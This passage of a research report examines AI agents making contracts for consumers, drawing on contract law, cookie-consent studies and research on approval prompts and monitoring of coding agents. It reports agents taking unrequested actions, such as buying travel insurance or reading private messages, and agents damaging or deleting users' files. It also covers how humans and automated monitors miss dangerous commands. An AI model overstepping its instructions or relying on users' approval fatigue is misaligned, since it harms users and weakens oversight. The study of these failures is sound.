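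Four of the five judges examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so they could trace the trades to the person who had written the rule. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They considered anything he learned up to the moment of the trades, so a programmer who discovers a fault and lets the software run on can't claim ignorance. Boonen passed this test because his main aim had been to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had not foreseen the chain of failures at Quoine.

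The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. They refused to ask what the traders would have agreed to if they had met face to face. Both sides had chosen to trade without knowing the terms beforehand, and neither had bargained for a right to review them, so the court would not add "another last look" for them.

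Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this gave the machines too much weight, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown, so the error was obvious as soon as a human looked. Mance would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood on learning the facts, and let Quoine undo the trades.

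The dissent's test is more workable for AI agents because the majority's method needs a programmer who wrote the rule that set the price. An agent that runs on an AI model may have no such rule, since its developer trained a general system and its user only typed a request. The trial judge in the same case expected the law to develop for computers that might be said to have minds of their own. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this problem for software that can respond differently to identical inputs. It is also uncertain how far *Quoine* applies beyond finance, because both companies were professional traders who knowingly chose automation, whereas people who ask a phone app to find cheaper broadband have made no comparable choice.

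### Rules for consumers and their assistants

The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, has written model rules for consumers who use digital assistants. Its members adopted them in April 2025 (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). They have no legal force, but legislators can borrow from them. The rules cover the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier and the contracts made with the assistant's help.

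The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) sets out the main provisions of the model rules. Under Article 6, the supplier must build in either a confirmation model or an objection model, or else let consumers opt out entirely. Under the confirmation model, the assistant waits for the consumer's approval, while under the objection model it goes ahead unless the consumer objects. Other articles deal with the supplier's conflicts of interest and require it to warn users about trading partners it knows to be a problem. Article 22 limits when an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, so a malfunction doesn't automatically bind the consumer to a contract.

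Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, asked at that webinar whether this is fair to traders when someone else's assistant behaves unpredictably. Tang also noted that the rules treat assistants as tools yet include features that resemble agency law. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission thought some of the obligations were too rigid and might discourage innovation. The trader's complaint is reasonable, since a shop can't inspect its customers' software. But it is a better argument for moving the loss to the supplier, who can test and fix the assistant, than for leaving it with the consumer.

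The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are drafting terms for contracts between businesses, which companies could adopt without waiting for legislation. Under the May 2026 draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), each side accepts the legal effects of what its system does, and neither may challenge a deal solely because no human supervised it. The Institute has not yet adopted the draft.

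The drafters found "unexpected outcome" hard to define and offer three versions. An outcome can be unexpected because it falls outside the purposes stated in the contract, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or because it departs from limits the user set. The choice of definition can change the result, since a £250 pair of running shoes would break a $100 limit even if a reasonable buyer might expect that price.

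The draft also has four options for what happens next. The simplest releases the party automatically. Another lets the party object promptly, after which both sides review the action and decide together whether it should stand. The other two require a party that wants to be released to give prompt notice, and one of them expressly keeps the party bound if it misses the deadline. Under three of the four options, somebody has to check what the system did soon after it did it. Businesses can assign staff to this but households mostly can't, which will matter when the project turns to consumers. The project runs until March 2027 and is meant to cover consumer contracts too, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

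### The internet contract again

The user in the earlier example asked for home internet "for under $50 a month", and the agent signed up for a plan at $45 a month that rises to $61 after a year and renews automatically. In most US states the user has a contract, because Section 14 allows one to form without human review and the user employed the agent to buy home internet. It is less clear whether the contract includes terms that only the agent saw.

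The user is probably bound by the provider's ordinary terms. If the provider showed them clearly beside a button marked "Agree and order", a person who pressed it without reading would have accepted them, and it would be odd if the same person could avoid those terms by sending software instead. The rise to $61 is more objectionable than a clause about the router, because the user cared most about price. But if the page displayed the rise, the provider did not hide it, and it had never seen the $50 instruction. First-year discounts are also common in broadband, so even Article 8 of the Model Law would be unlikely to help the user. The Ugandan and South African exception wouldn't help either, because the user could have opened the page. The European Law Institute's Article 22 gives the user a better argument, that a reasonable person would expect an assistant with a price limit to ask before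 accepting a contract that later exceeds that limit.

The American rules on conspicuous notice fit software agents badly. Courts developed the rules for human readers and look at a link's size, its colour and its distance from the button. An agent that reads a page's underlying text finds a pale link in the footer as easily as a bold one at the top. If the agent's reading counts as notice to the user, the agent could bind the user to browse-wrap terms that would not have applied if the user had visited the site themselves. If its reading never counts, a shop can't give notice to a customer who sends an agent, however clear the page is. A sensible compromise would be to ask whether the page would have given a person fair notice.

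A person may agree to a website's terms even by rejecting its cookies. In *When You Reject Cookies, You Might Be Agreeing to Arbitration*, the law professor Eric Goldman discusses a man who said he had clicked "Reject All Cookies" on the website of the retailer Harbor Freight. That click may have counted as agreement to the site's terms of use, which included an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver. An agent told to always refuse cookies could agree to such clauses on every comparison site it visits.

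No court appears to have decided whether terms that only an AI agent saw bind its user. In *Hoover v Cleo AI*, the users dealt with the screens themselves. A March 2026 order in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity concerned an agent's access to customers' accounts, not the formation of contracts (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The law firm FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* predicts that courts will keep asking the familiar questions about notice and assent, but will find it harder to say when assent happened. It could happen at the user's first instruction, when the agent's settings are chosen, at the checkout click or when the payment is approved. For the internet contract, the user knew about the $50 limit when giving the first instruction and about $45 when the payment was approved, but may not have known about $61 at any of these four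 points.

A user who can't escape the contract may still have a right to correct an error or reverse a payment. If not, the user could try to recover the money from the agent's developer. Proskauer found that the makers of early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and asked users to cover any claims that arose from using them. Unless a court finds those terms unconscionable or a consumer law overrides them, the user bears the cost of the agent's mistake.

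## What cookie-consent research found

Cookie banners have tested on a large scale how people respond to requests for consent. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, and advertisers use cookies to recognise the same person on many sites. A 2009 EU directive requires websites to get permission before storing cookies, except those that a service can't work without, such as cookies that keep track of a shopping basket. In May 2018 the GDPR raised the standard for that permission. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) cites figures showing that about 62% of popular European websites had a banner soon afterwards, up from 46% that January. Researchers have since varied the banners, counted the clicks and checked which cookies the sites stored afterwards.

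### How design changes the answer

Between November 2018 and March 2019, Utz and colleagues varied the cookie banner on a German-language shopping site and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. They didn't ask the visitors for permission, partly because they expected most people to ignore a notice asking for it.

The researchers first tested different positions for the banner. A box in the bottom left corner got a response from 37% of visitors, while a thin bar across the top got one from 3%. The box probably did better because it covered text that people were trying to read.

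They then tried banners that listed purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with a tick box for each. Among visitors who made a clear choice, 83.55% accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16% (two of 1,239) when the boxes were empty. Cookiebot, which sells ready-made banners, supplied about three million records from 2,000 other sites for comparison. On those sites, the figures were 98.84% with ticked boxes and 5.59% with empty ones. In a last experiment, neither changing "uses cookies" to "collects your data" nor removing the link to the privacy policy made much difference.

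Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested how removing the "reject all" button from the first page of a consent pop-up affects acceptance. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed a pop-up on every fourth web page they visited, and each person answered 32 pop-ups in eight designs. Removing the button raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, although people could still refuse on the pop-up's next page.

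Listing the purposes on the first page lowered acceptance by about 9 percentage points, and listing the companies that would receive the data lowered it by 20. The researchers took the company names from real banners but chose some that were foreign or looked like gibberish, which may explain part of the 20-point drop.

The sample was small, with only forty people, mostly students. A larger experiment has since found the same effect, though a weaker one. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) followed US participants across thousands of websites for a week, using a browser extension that showed one of six banners and then enforced the person's choice where it could. Hiding the reject option cut refusals by 17.8% on sites the researchers sent people to, and by 9.4% on sites people visited on their own. Moving "accept" to the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8%, and greying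 out the other buttons raised it by less than 2%.

The evidence on colour seems to conflict. In Utz and colleagues' experiment, 51% of phone users clicked "accept" when it was a highlighted button and 39% when it was a plain text link, on a banner that offered no other option. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl and colleagues had people answer consent requests on a series of news websites and found no effect of highlighting. Neither did a later study by Berens and colleagues, according to *Cookiescanner* (Gundelach and Herrmann, 2023). Graßl and colleagues suspected that people had seen so many bright "accept" buttons that one more made no difference. Berens and colleagues did find a strong effect when the option to decline was a link instead of a button. Utz and colleagues also compared a button with a link, so their visitors may have been responding to the button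 more than to its colour.

### How many banners follow the rules

Utz and colleagues examined 1,000 cookie-consent banners that popular European sites displayed in August 2018, three months after the GDPR took effect. They found that 28% offered no option, 68% had only a button to confirm, and just 3% let visitors choose between accepting and declining.

A year later, Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 popular UK sites, each using one of five common ready-made banners, against three minimal conditions. Visitors had to do something definite to consent, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. About a third treated actions like scrolling, or simply arriving at the site, as consent.

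Both results are now out of date. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that pre-ticked boxes don't count as valid consent. More than half of the sites in Nouwens and colleagues' sample had used them. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that by December 2024 they appeared on only 1.3% of EU sites' banners. At the end of 2021 the French regulator fined Google and Meta for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. Around that time, the share of banners with both accept and refuse buttons on the first page rose from 15% to 48% within a year in a sample of German sites.

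Newer counts show the same trend but different levels of compliance. Grossman and colleagues visited about 1,000 EU sites from an address in Paris and labelled the banners by hand. They judged 45% fully compliant, 26% clearly non-compliant, and the rest in between. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. They treat these figures as a lower bound because web archives miss many banners.

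The archive also collected its copies from American addresses. Grossman and colleagues found that 13.9% of EU sites changed their banner for visitors from the US, and most of those removed it, although the GDPR still applied. An agent whose browser runs in an American data centre may therefore never see the choice a user in Paris would get.

Enforcement explains much of the improvement. In January 2025 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), announced that it had written to 134 of the country's 200 biggest websites about their cookies and would go on to check the top 1,000. By December, 979 of the 1,000 passed. Of these, 564 had failed at first and changed after the ICO contacted them, and only 17 cases reached a preliminary enforcement notice. Bitdefender's *Accept All Cookies?* explains that the regulator checked both whether rejecting was as easy as accepting and whether sites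 held back advertising cookies until the visitor had chosen.

Most banners on Britain's biggest sites used to break the rules, but that changed after they were checked. Smaller sites and other countries lag behind. In Dimova and colleagues' data for 2024, 61% of Danish banners had a reject option, compared with 14% of Lithuanian ones. Compliance was higher where regulators had published guidance on banners and, to a lesser degree, where they had pursued more cases. These are correlations, and a country where people care about privacy may have both an active regulator and careful website owners.

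A banner can follow the rules and still steer people. Grossman and colleagues used a computer-vision model to estimate which parts of a screen draw the eye, and found that "accept" stood out more than the other buttons on 38% of compliant banners. If the experiments on colour are right, some of this steering has little effect on what people choose. But the model also detects refusal options presented as links, which do seem to make people more likely to accept.

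Some sites track people without showing a banner, and studies that score only banners leave these sites out. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (April 2026) reports that, among 525 popular sites it tested in every country, those without a banner contacted 9.6 trackers on average, against 7.6 for those with one. The pattern reversed on sites popular in only one country.

### What happens after the click

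A visitor who rejects cookies usually sees the same page as one who accepts them, and has no easy way to find out whether the site complied. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect My Choice?* (2020), Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos examined the signals that banners pass to advertisers. They found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites reported consent before the visitor had chosen anything, according to Nouwens and colleagues, and that nearly 8% disregarded the choice the visitor then made. In an earlier test of 2,000 sites, which Utz and colleagues describe, only 2.5% deleted any cookies after a refusal.

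Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, ran an automated test on 838 banners from EU sites between January and October 2025. On 44% of them, third-party cookies were set before the visitor made a choice, and on 23%, cookies remained after a refusal. The tool found no way to withdraw consent on 42%. Of the sites that did allow withdrawal, it classed 57% as making withdrawal too hard, though failing to mention the right to withdraw on the banner's first page was enough for that classification.

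These figures suggest that the problem persists, but they shouldn't be treated as exact rates. The same tool probably misjudges layouts, because it found no banners that highlighted "accept" or put refusal behind a settings menu, while Grossman and colleagues found many of both. Its cookie records don't depend on layout in the same way, but the site may need some of the cookies that remain after a refusal. The older studies also used different methods, so we can't tell from these numbers whether sites have become more honest.

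Utz and colleagues asked 94 people what would happen if they clicked "decline". Twelve expected the site to keep collecting data as if they had accepted, and another 28 thought they would lose access to the site.

### Half an hour of reading per site

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, put the cost of reading every online policy at $780 billion. It covered the privacy policies that sites linked to, before most sites had consent banners. The banners then added more to read. Nouwens and colleagues found that the typical UK site that listed its advertising partners and other outside companies named 315 of them. Where a site described these companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading, not counting the companies' own privacy policies.

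Farronato and colleagues' participants dealt with 53 different websites in a week. If every site had a list of that length, reading them all would take 28 hours. This is a rough estimate, since many sites list fewer companies, but even a quarter of that time would be seven hours a week.

Participants spent far less time than that, averaging 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner. In Nouwens and colleagues' experiment, 93% of interactions ended on the first page, and when people saw a list, they didn't scroll through it 69% of the time. People selected particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers, so consent was almost never as specific as the GDPR intends.

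Shorter sentences would help people who want to read cookie banners. Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Senseful Consense*, used an AI model to match banner text from 200 websites to the advertising industry's standard list of purposes, then replaced the text with plain descriptions. This lowered the reading level from that of a college graduate to that of a 12- or 13-year-old. But the plain version still left out any purpose that the original banner had omitted.

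### What an acceptance rate can show

Reported consent rates for cookie banners range from 0.16% to over 90%, and neither figure measures what people want. Quantcast, a large supplier of banners, once announced the higher rate after a billion requests. Utz and colleagues found the lower one using boxes that were unticked by default.

The acceptance rate depends partly on which visitors are counted. In a 2023 study by Advance Metrics, which Bećirović and colleagues cite, 68% of visitors ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted everything and 5.3% rejected everything. The acceptance rate was therefore about a quarter among all visitors and about four in five among those who gave an answer. A company could accurately quote the higher figure as evidence that the public likes tracking.

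Defaults make it harder to tell what a visitor's click means. Utz and colleagues counted visitors who pressed "submit" as declining if the boxes were empty and as accepting if they were ticked, but both groups may only have wanted the banner to go away. When the team asked visitors why they had clicked, 44 of 61 said the banner annoyed them and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. These shares are rough because very few visitors answered the survey. On the same site, more visitors accepted than declined when the banner had two equally prominent buttons.

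People's accounts of their own behaviour are no more reliable. A third of respondents to a 2024 survey by the research firm Bitkom Research said that they customise their cookie choices, but in the Advance Metrics study, 0.4% of visitors opened the detailed settings.

Experiments have their own weaknesses. Grossman and colleagues cite a review that warned of small samples and of people who accept out of habit after years of banners that gave them no real choice. They add that participants may accept more readily than they would at home because they expect researchers to look after their data. Nouwens and colleagues dropped 8 of their original 48 participants, who said the study itself had influenced their answers. Some had accepted everything to give the researchers more data. Farronato and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving the choices real consequences, but all of their participants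 had agreed to install software that recorded their browsing, so they may mind tracking less than most people do.

Acceptance rates are still useful for comparing two designs shown to similar people. If removing one button raises acceptance by 22 percentage points, the button affects whether people accept, whatever the true level of support for cookies. The rates are much weaker evidence of what people prefer, and they include both considered and reflexive acceptances without distinguishing them.

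### Manipulation, or too many questions

Cookie banners may fail because websites rig them, in which case a fair banner on every site would solve most of the problem. But asking people the same question on every site may never produce meaningful consent, however fair the banner is. If so, regulators can't fix the problem by improving banners.

There is good evidence that manipulative banner design affects people's choices. When Farronato and colleagues showed people a neutral banner, 31% varied their choices from one site to another, compared with 69% when the design varied too. Many people seem to have a usual answer that a change of layout can alter. In Nouwens and colleagues' experiment, participants whose answers did not match their ideal settings most often blamed the interface. Some felt that the pop-up had forced them to accept, even though they could have refused on the second page.

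Even with Farronato and colleagues' neutral banner, which put "accept", "reject" and "settings" one click away and highlighted none of them, 61% to 65% of choices were to accept everything. Some of these people may like personalised pages, and others may have clicked a button without considering the choice. During ordinary browsing, the second most common response, after accepting, was to close the banner. About half of participants (52%) thought that this rejected cookies, but most US sites treat it as acceptance. Equally prominent buttons don't correct that mistake, but a plain statement of what closing the banner does might.

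The experiment also tested repetition directly. Half of the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes during ordinary browsing, and the other half at most once an hour. Their choices didn't differ significantly. This comparison was planned in advance and listed in the registered design (Fradkin, 2024, *Cookie Consent Dark Patterns and Website Competition*). The result is evidence against the idea that a few extra requests quickly change people's answers, but it provides little evidence about habits that people had formed over years of browsing before they joined.

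Answering repeated banners takes time, which Farronato and colleagues value at about $4 per person per week, using an average wage of $36 an hour. They then built a model of people's choices to compare reforms. Replacing the usual US banner with a fair one, while still treating a closed banner as acceptance, was worth $0.60 a week. Making sure people understood what closing a banner does added $0.20, and letting them choose once in the browser added $3.70 more.

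By this estimate, asking once is worth over four times as much as asking fairly and clearly on every site. The model assumes that a person's choice on a neutral banner reflects what they want, apart from mistakes about closing it, so it leaves out any harm from uses of data that people never understood. The result also depends heavily on how the model values a few seconds of someone's time, which some people would consider worth nothing. But even people who varied their answers between sites did better with a single choice, because customising wasn't worth the interruptions.

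Research on plain language so far gives little reason to think clearer banners would fix the system. Bećirović and colleagues' rewritten texts score well on readability formulas, but these formulas measure words and sentences, not whether visitors read them. Simpler wording made little difference to the people in Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment. Using words a 12-year-old knows also doesn't make it easier to get through 315 company names in seven seconds.

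Manipulative design explains much of why the same person accepts cookies on one site and refuses them on another, and regulators have shown that they can reduce it. It doesn't explain why people misjudge the close button on a neutral banner, or why so few make specific choices when the options are in front of them. Even when the banners are fair, asking on each site fails to get informed consent. The evidence for this concerns reading time, confusion and cost, and there is much less evidence that the number of requests changes people's answers.

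### What applies to agents

The percentages from cookie studies don't carry over to approvals of an agent's transactions. A wrong cookie choice rarely has consequences the visitor can see, whereas a wrong approval can cost $732 for a year of internet at the higher price. People may look harder at a payment. They also asked the agent to do the job, so a prompt about it interrupts them less than a banner on a page they opened to read the news. Approving is usually the right answer if the agent has done its work, so a 95% approval rate would mean something different from a 95% acceptance rate for cookies. Birrell and colleagues warn against applying specific results even from one country or period to another. Only six of the 270 papers they reviewed looked at privacy laws outside the United States and Europe.

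The biggest difference between a cookie banner and an agent's consent prompt is the incentive of the party asking. The banner's owner profits when the user accepts, whereas an agent's provider can profit from protecting its user. The provider could use the prompt to point out the renewal clause that the broadband company would rather leave in the small print. Software can also read 8,000 words about advertising partners in seconds, and could check which cookies remain after it has refused them.

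But the provider may have commercial interests of its own, such as wanting agents to finish tasks instead of stopping. It can then use the same design tricks as a website, and the experiments suggest which ones to watch for. A prompt with "approve" on the first screen and "cancel" in a menu will get more approvals than one with both on the first screen.

The default when the user doesn't answer matters just as much. Participants in Nouwens and colleagues' study ignored a banner 3.6 times as often when it left the page usable as when it blocked the page. Phone notifications are easy to ignore too. If the agent treats silence as permission, many users will have agreed to things they never looked at. Half of Farronato and colleagues' participants assumed that dismissing a banner meant no, and users who assume the same about notifications will also be wrong about what they agreed to. For a contract,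 cancelling when there is no answer is safer, though the user may miss a good price.

Regulators would find agents' prompts harder to police than cookie banners. Anyone can open a homepage and see its banner, which is how the ICO could test 1,000 sites within a year. An agent's prompts appear inside private accounts and change with the task. A regulator would need test accounts or the provider's records to find out how often users could refuse as easily as accept, and whether the agent then followed their choice.

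The finding about the first page applies most directly to the internet contract. Nouwens and colleagues included a "more options" link in seven of their eight designs, and people clicked it 88 times in 1,280 pop-ups. A prompt that shows $45 and puts the rise to $61 behind "see details" would technically disclose both prices, but most users would probably approve after seeing only the first, so both prices need to be on the same screen.

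## What people notice in permission dialogs and approval prompts

Research on cookie consent does not settle how years of repeated requests affect people's attention. Studies of security warnings, phone permissions and AI agents' prompts provide better evidence.

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a signal that recurs without consequence, as when someone who moves in beside a railway stops hearing the trains. Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who have seen many requests to approve new ones without examining them. Habituation can cause it, but so can tiredness, hurry, or a reasonable guess that the next request will be as harmless as the last fifty. Designers need to know the cause, because changing a prompt's appearance may regain the attention of someone who has stopped noticing it but won't help much with someone who has decided that reading prompts is a waste of time.

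Researchers have to infer attention from how people's answers change as requests pile up, how long they take to answer, where they look, and what they say when asked. All of these measures can mislead. A person who approves in one second may have recognised a familiar request, and people tend to overrate their own care. A better test is to plant a request that any attentive person would refuse and count how many people approve it, because the researchers then know the right answer. However, the setting is usually artificial.

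In an experiment published in 2015, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues tested for habituation by showing people the same security warnings repeatedly in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second viewing, but less so for warnings whose appearance kept changing. The scans show that people process a repeated warning less, but not whether they then make a worse decision. In a later three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones, people heeded the warnings less over time, and the decline was again slower when the design varied.

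### Warnings that worked and warnings that didn't

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation, and people had to accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users in 2011 and watched 25 others choose and install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Repetition can't fully explain this inattention, because 42% of the people in the laboratory didn't know permissions existed. But a fifth could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions an app requested.

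Research on web browser warnings found more encouraging results. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. These full-page warnings appeared when a site was on a list of dangerous sites, or when the browser could not confirm its identity from its security certificate. The table shows how often people continued to the site anyway.

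| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a site that imitates another to steal information) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore heeded five of the six warnings. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which differed from Firefox's in several ways. Firefox remembered a site that the user had chosen to trust, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright if their certificates failed, so its users could not choose to turn back from those. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

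They also found signs of fatigue. People continued past Chrome's most common certificate error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for an expired certificate, and they decided faster on the common error. Almost half of those who continued clicked within 1.5 seconds, while people who turned back took longer. Many certificate warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites, so clicking through them could be sensible. Warnings about malicious software were almost always right, and people mostly obeyed them.

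Some obvious remedies did little. Chrome users had to click twice to get past warnings about malicious software and phishing, yet they did so more often than Firefox users, who had to click once. People opened the link to further explanation on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Google had more success when it later redesigned the whole warning to make the safe choice stand out, and the share of people who took that choice rose from 37% to 62%.

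Many people also refuse Apple's tracking prompt. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites, through a dialog with one button to allow tracking and another to ask the app not to. Estimates of the refusal rate depend on which apps and users the analysts counted, but all of them are substantial. The dialog differs from many cookie banners in that it concerns one practice people can understand, refusing takes one tap, and Apple doesn't let apps withhold features from people who refuse.

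### Approving an agent's actions

The best figures on agents come from software development, where people have used them longest. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Under manual review, it asks the developer for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither article explains how the company counted, so the higher number may not mean that users became less careful.

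Many developers also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off all permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that control their computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Developers describe much the same behaviour themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that reading every request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

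But developers give some prompts more attention than others. In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This is sensible if the prompt makes clear which kind of request it is.

Carefully reviewing an agent's finished work doesn't seem to make people careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference is too small to rule out chance. The most neglected requests were for access to the internet or connected services, which 36% of developers often approved without close review.

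Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The data are self-reported and the sample wasn't meant to represent all developers, but the results give little support to the idea that warning users about agents will make them read the prompts.

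### One dangerous command

In its most direct test of attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Each tester approved or refused an agent's requests in an environment built for the study. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester chose.

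Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which an AI model checks each action and blocks those it judges too risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point. Both missed the other 110.

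Testers also did worse as they answered more prompts. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the planted command, or how many saw it late. If fast clickers reached the fiftieth prompt more often than careful readers, they would make up more of the testers who saw the command late, which could explain part of the decline.

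Akhawe and Felt's review of earlier laboratory work gives reason to doubt that developers miss 86% of dangerous commands in their own projects. In one study of browser warnings, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords. Anthropic's testers were not risking their own projects, and they may have thought a strange command was part of the exercise. The 13.6% detection rate is therefore probably too low for people doing real work, by an unknown amount.

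Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this, and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had something at stake, so the result strengthens the case that manual approval misses a lot. However, this wasn't an experiment, and developers may choose manual approval for their riskiest jobs. Flagged sessions also aren't typical.

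Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and says in the same article that business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that constant approvals don't keep people safe but asks for more independent confirmation of how well auto mode resists attacks. Anthropic was more cautious about the comparison in an earlier article. In a small set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the automated check missed 17%, and Anthropic conceded that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The tester study compares the check with how people usually answer prompts, which is a much lower standard than careful review.

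A shopper might do better than the testers, because anyone can see that $45 is less than $50, whereas a developer has to work out what a command will do. But a shopper might also do worse, because the planted command was clearly dangerous, while a clause that renews a contract for another year looks like ordinary small print.

### Prompts that leave out the consequence

Even an attentive person can't give informed approval if the prompt doesn't describe what will happen. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged, deleted or exposed files or had a flaw that could let them do so. They traced the causes to the AI model, the software that runs it and the person reviewing its actions, often in combination. User review played a part in 105 cases. In 80 of these, users let the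 agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information. A few cases involved both.

Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who asked an agent to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for both words, rather than just the file's name and the word before and after. It also included an option to stop asking about that type of command. The researchers argue that long or cryptic prompts encourage people to approve everything, so poor information and fatigue make each other worse. People have less reason to read the next prompt if reading the last one didn't help them decide.

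Public reports can't show how often uninformative prompts lead to harm, because people post about disasters, not about the prompts that went well. The reports do show that approval can fail before fatigue sets in. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without checking them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people look more closely when they have something concrete to check.

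A consumer prompt in short, ordinary words can still be as uninformative as a script, for example if it shows the internet contract's $45 price but not the later rise to $61.

### Travel insurance and a lounge pass

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment on approval in a setting much closer to consumer agreements. People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond what anyone had asked. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any sum of money or recipient.

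The 34 people who had to decide on every action did much better than Anthropic's testers. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unnecessary ones. About a third let the agent buy $12 travel insurance or a $25 airport lounge pass that they hadn't requested, and a similar share let it read their private messages. A fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling. 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but many people would find that helpful, so some of these approvals may have been real consent. Participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, roughly as long as people spend on a neutral cookie banner.

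Several things could explain why the participants refused so much more often. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and supervising the agent was their only task. More than a third of the requests were unnecessary, so anyone who read them soon found something to refuse, whereas developers may see a long run of harmless commands before a bad one. But the participants had no real money at stake, which could have made them more careless than they would be at home.

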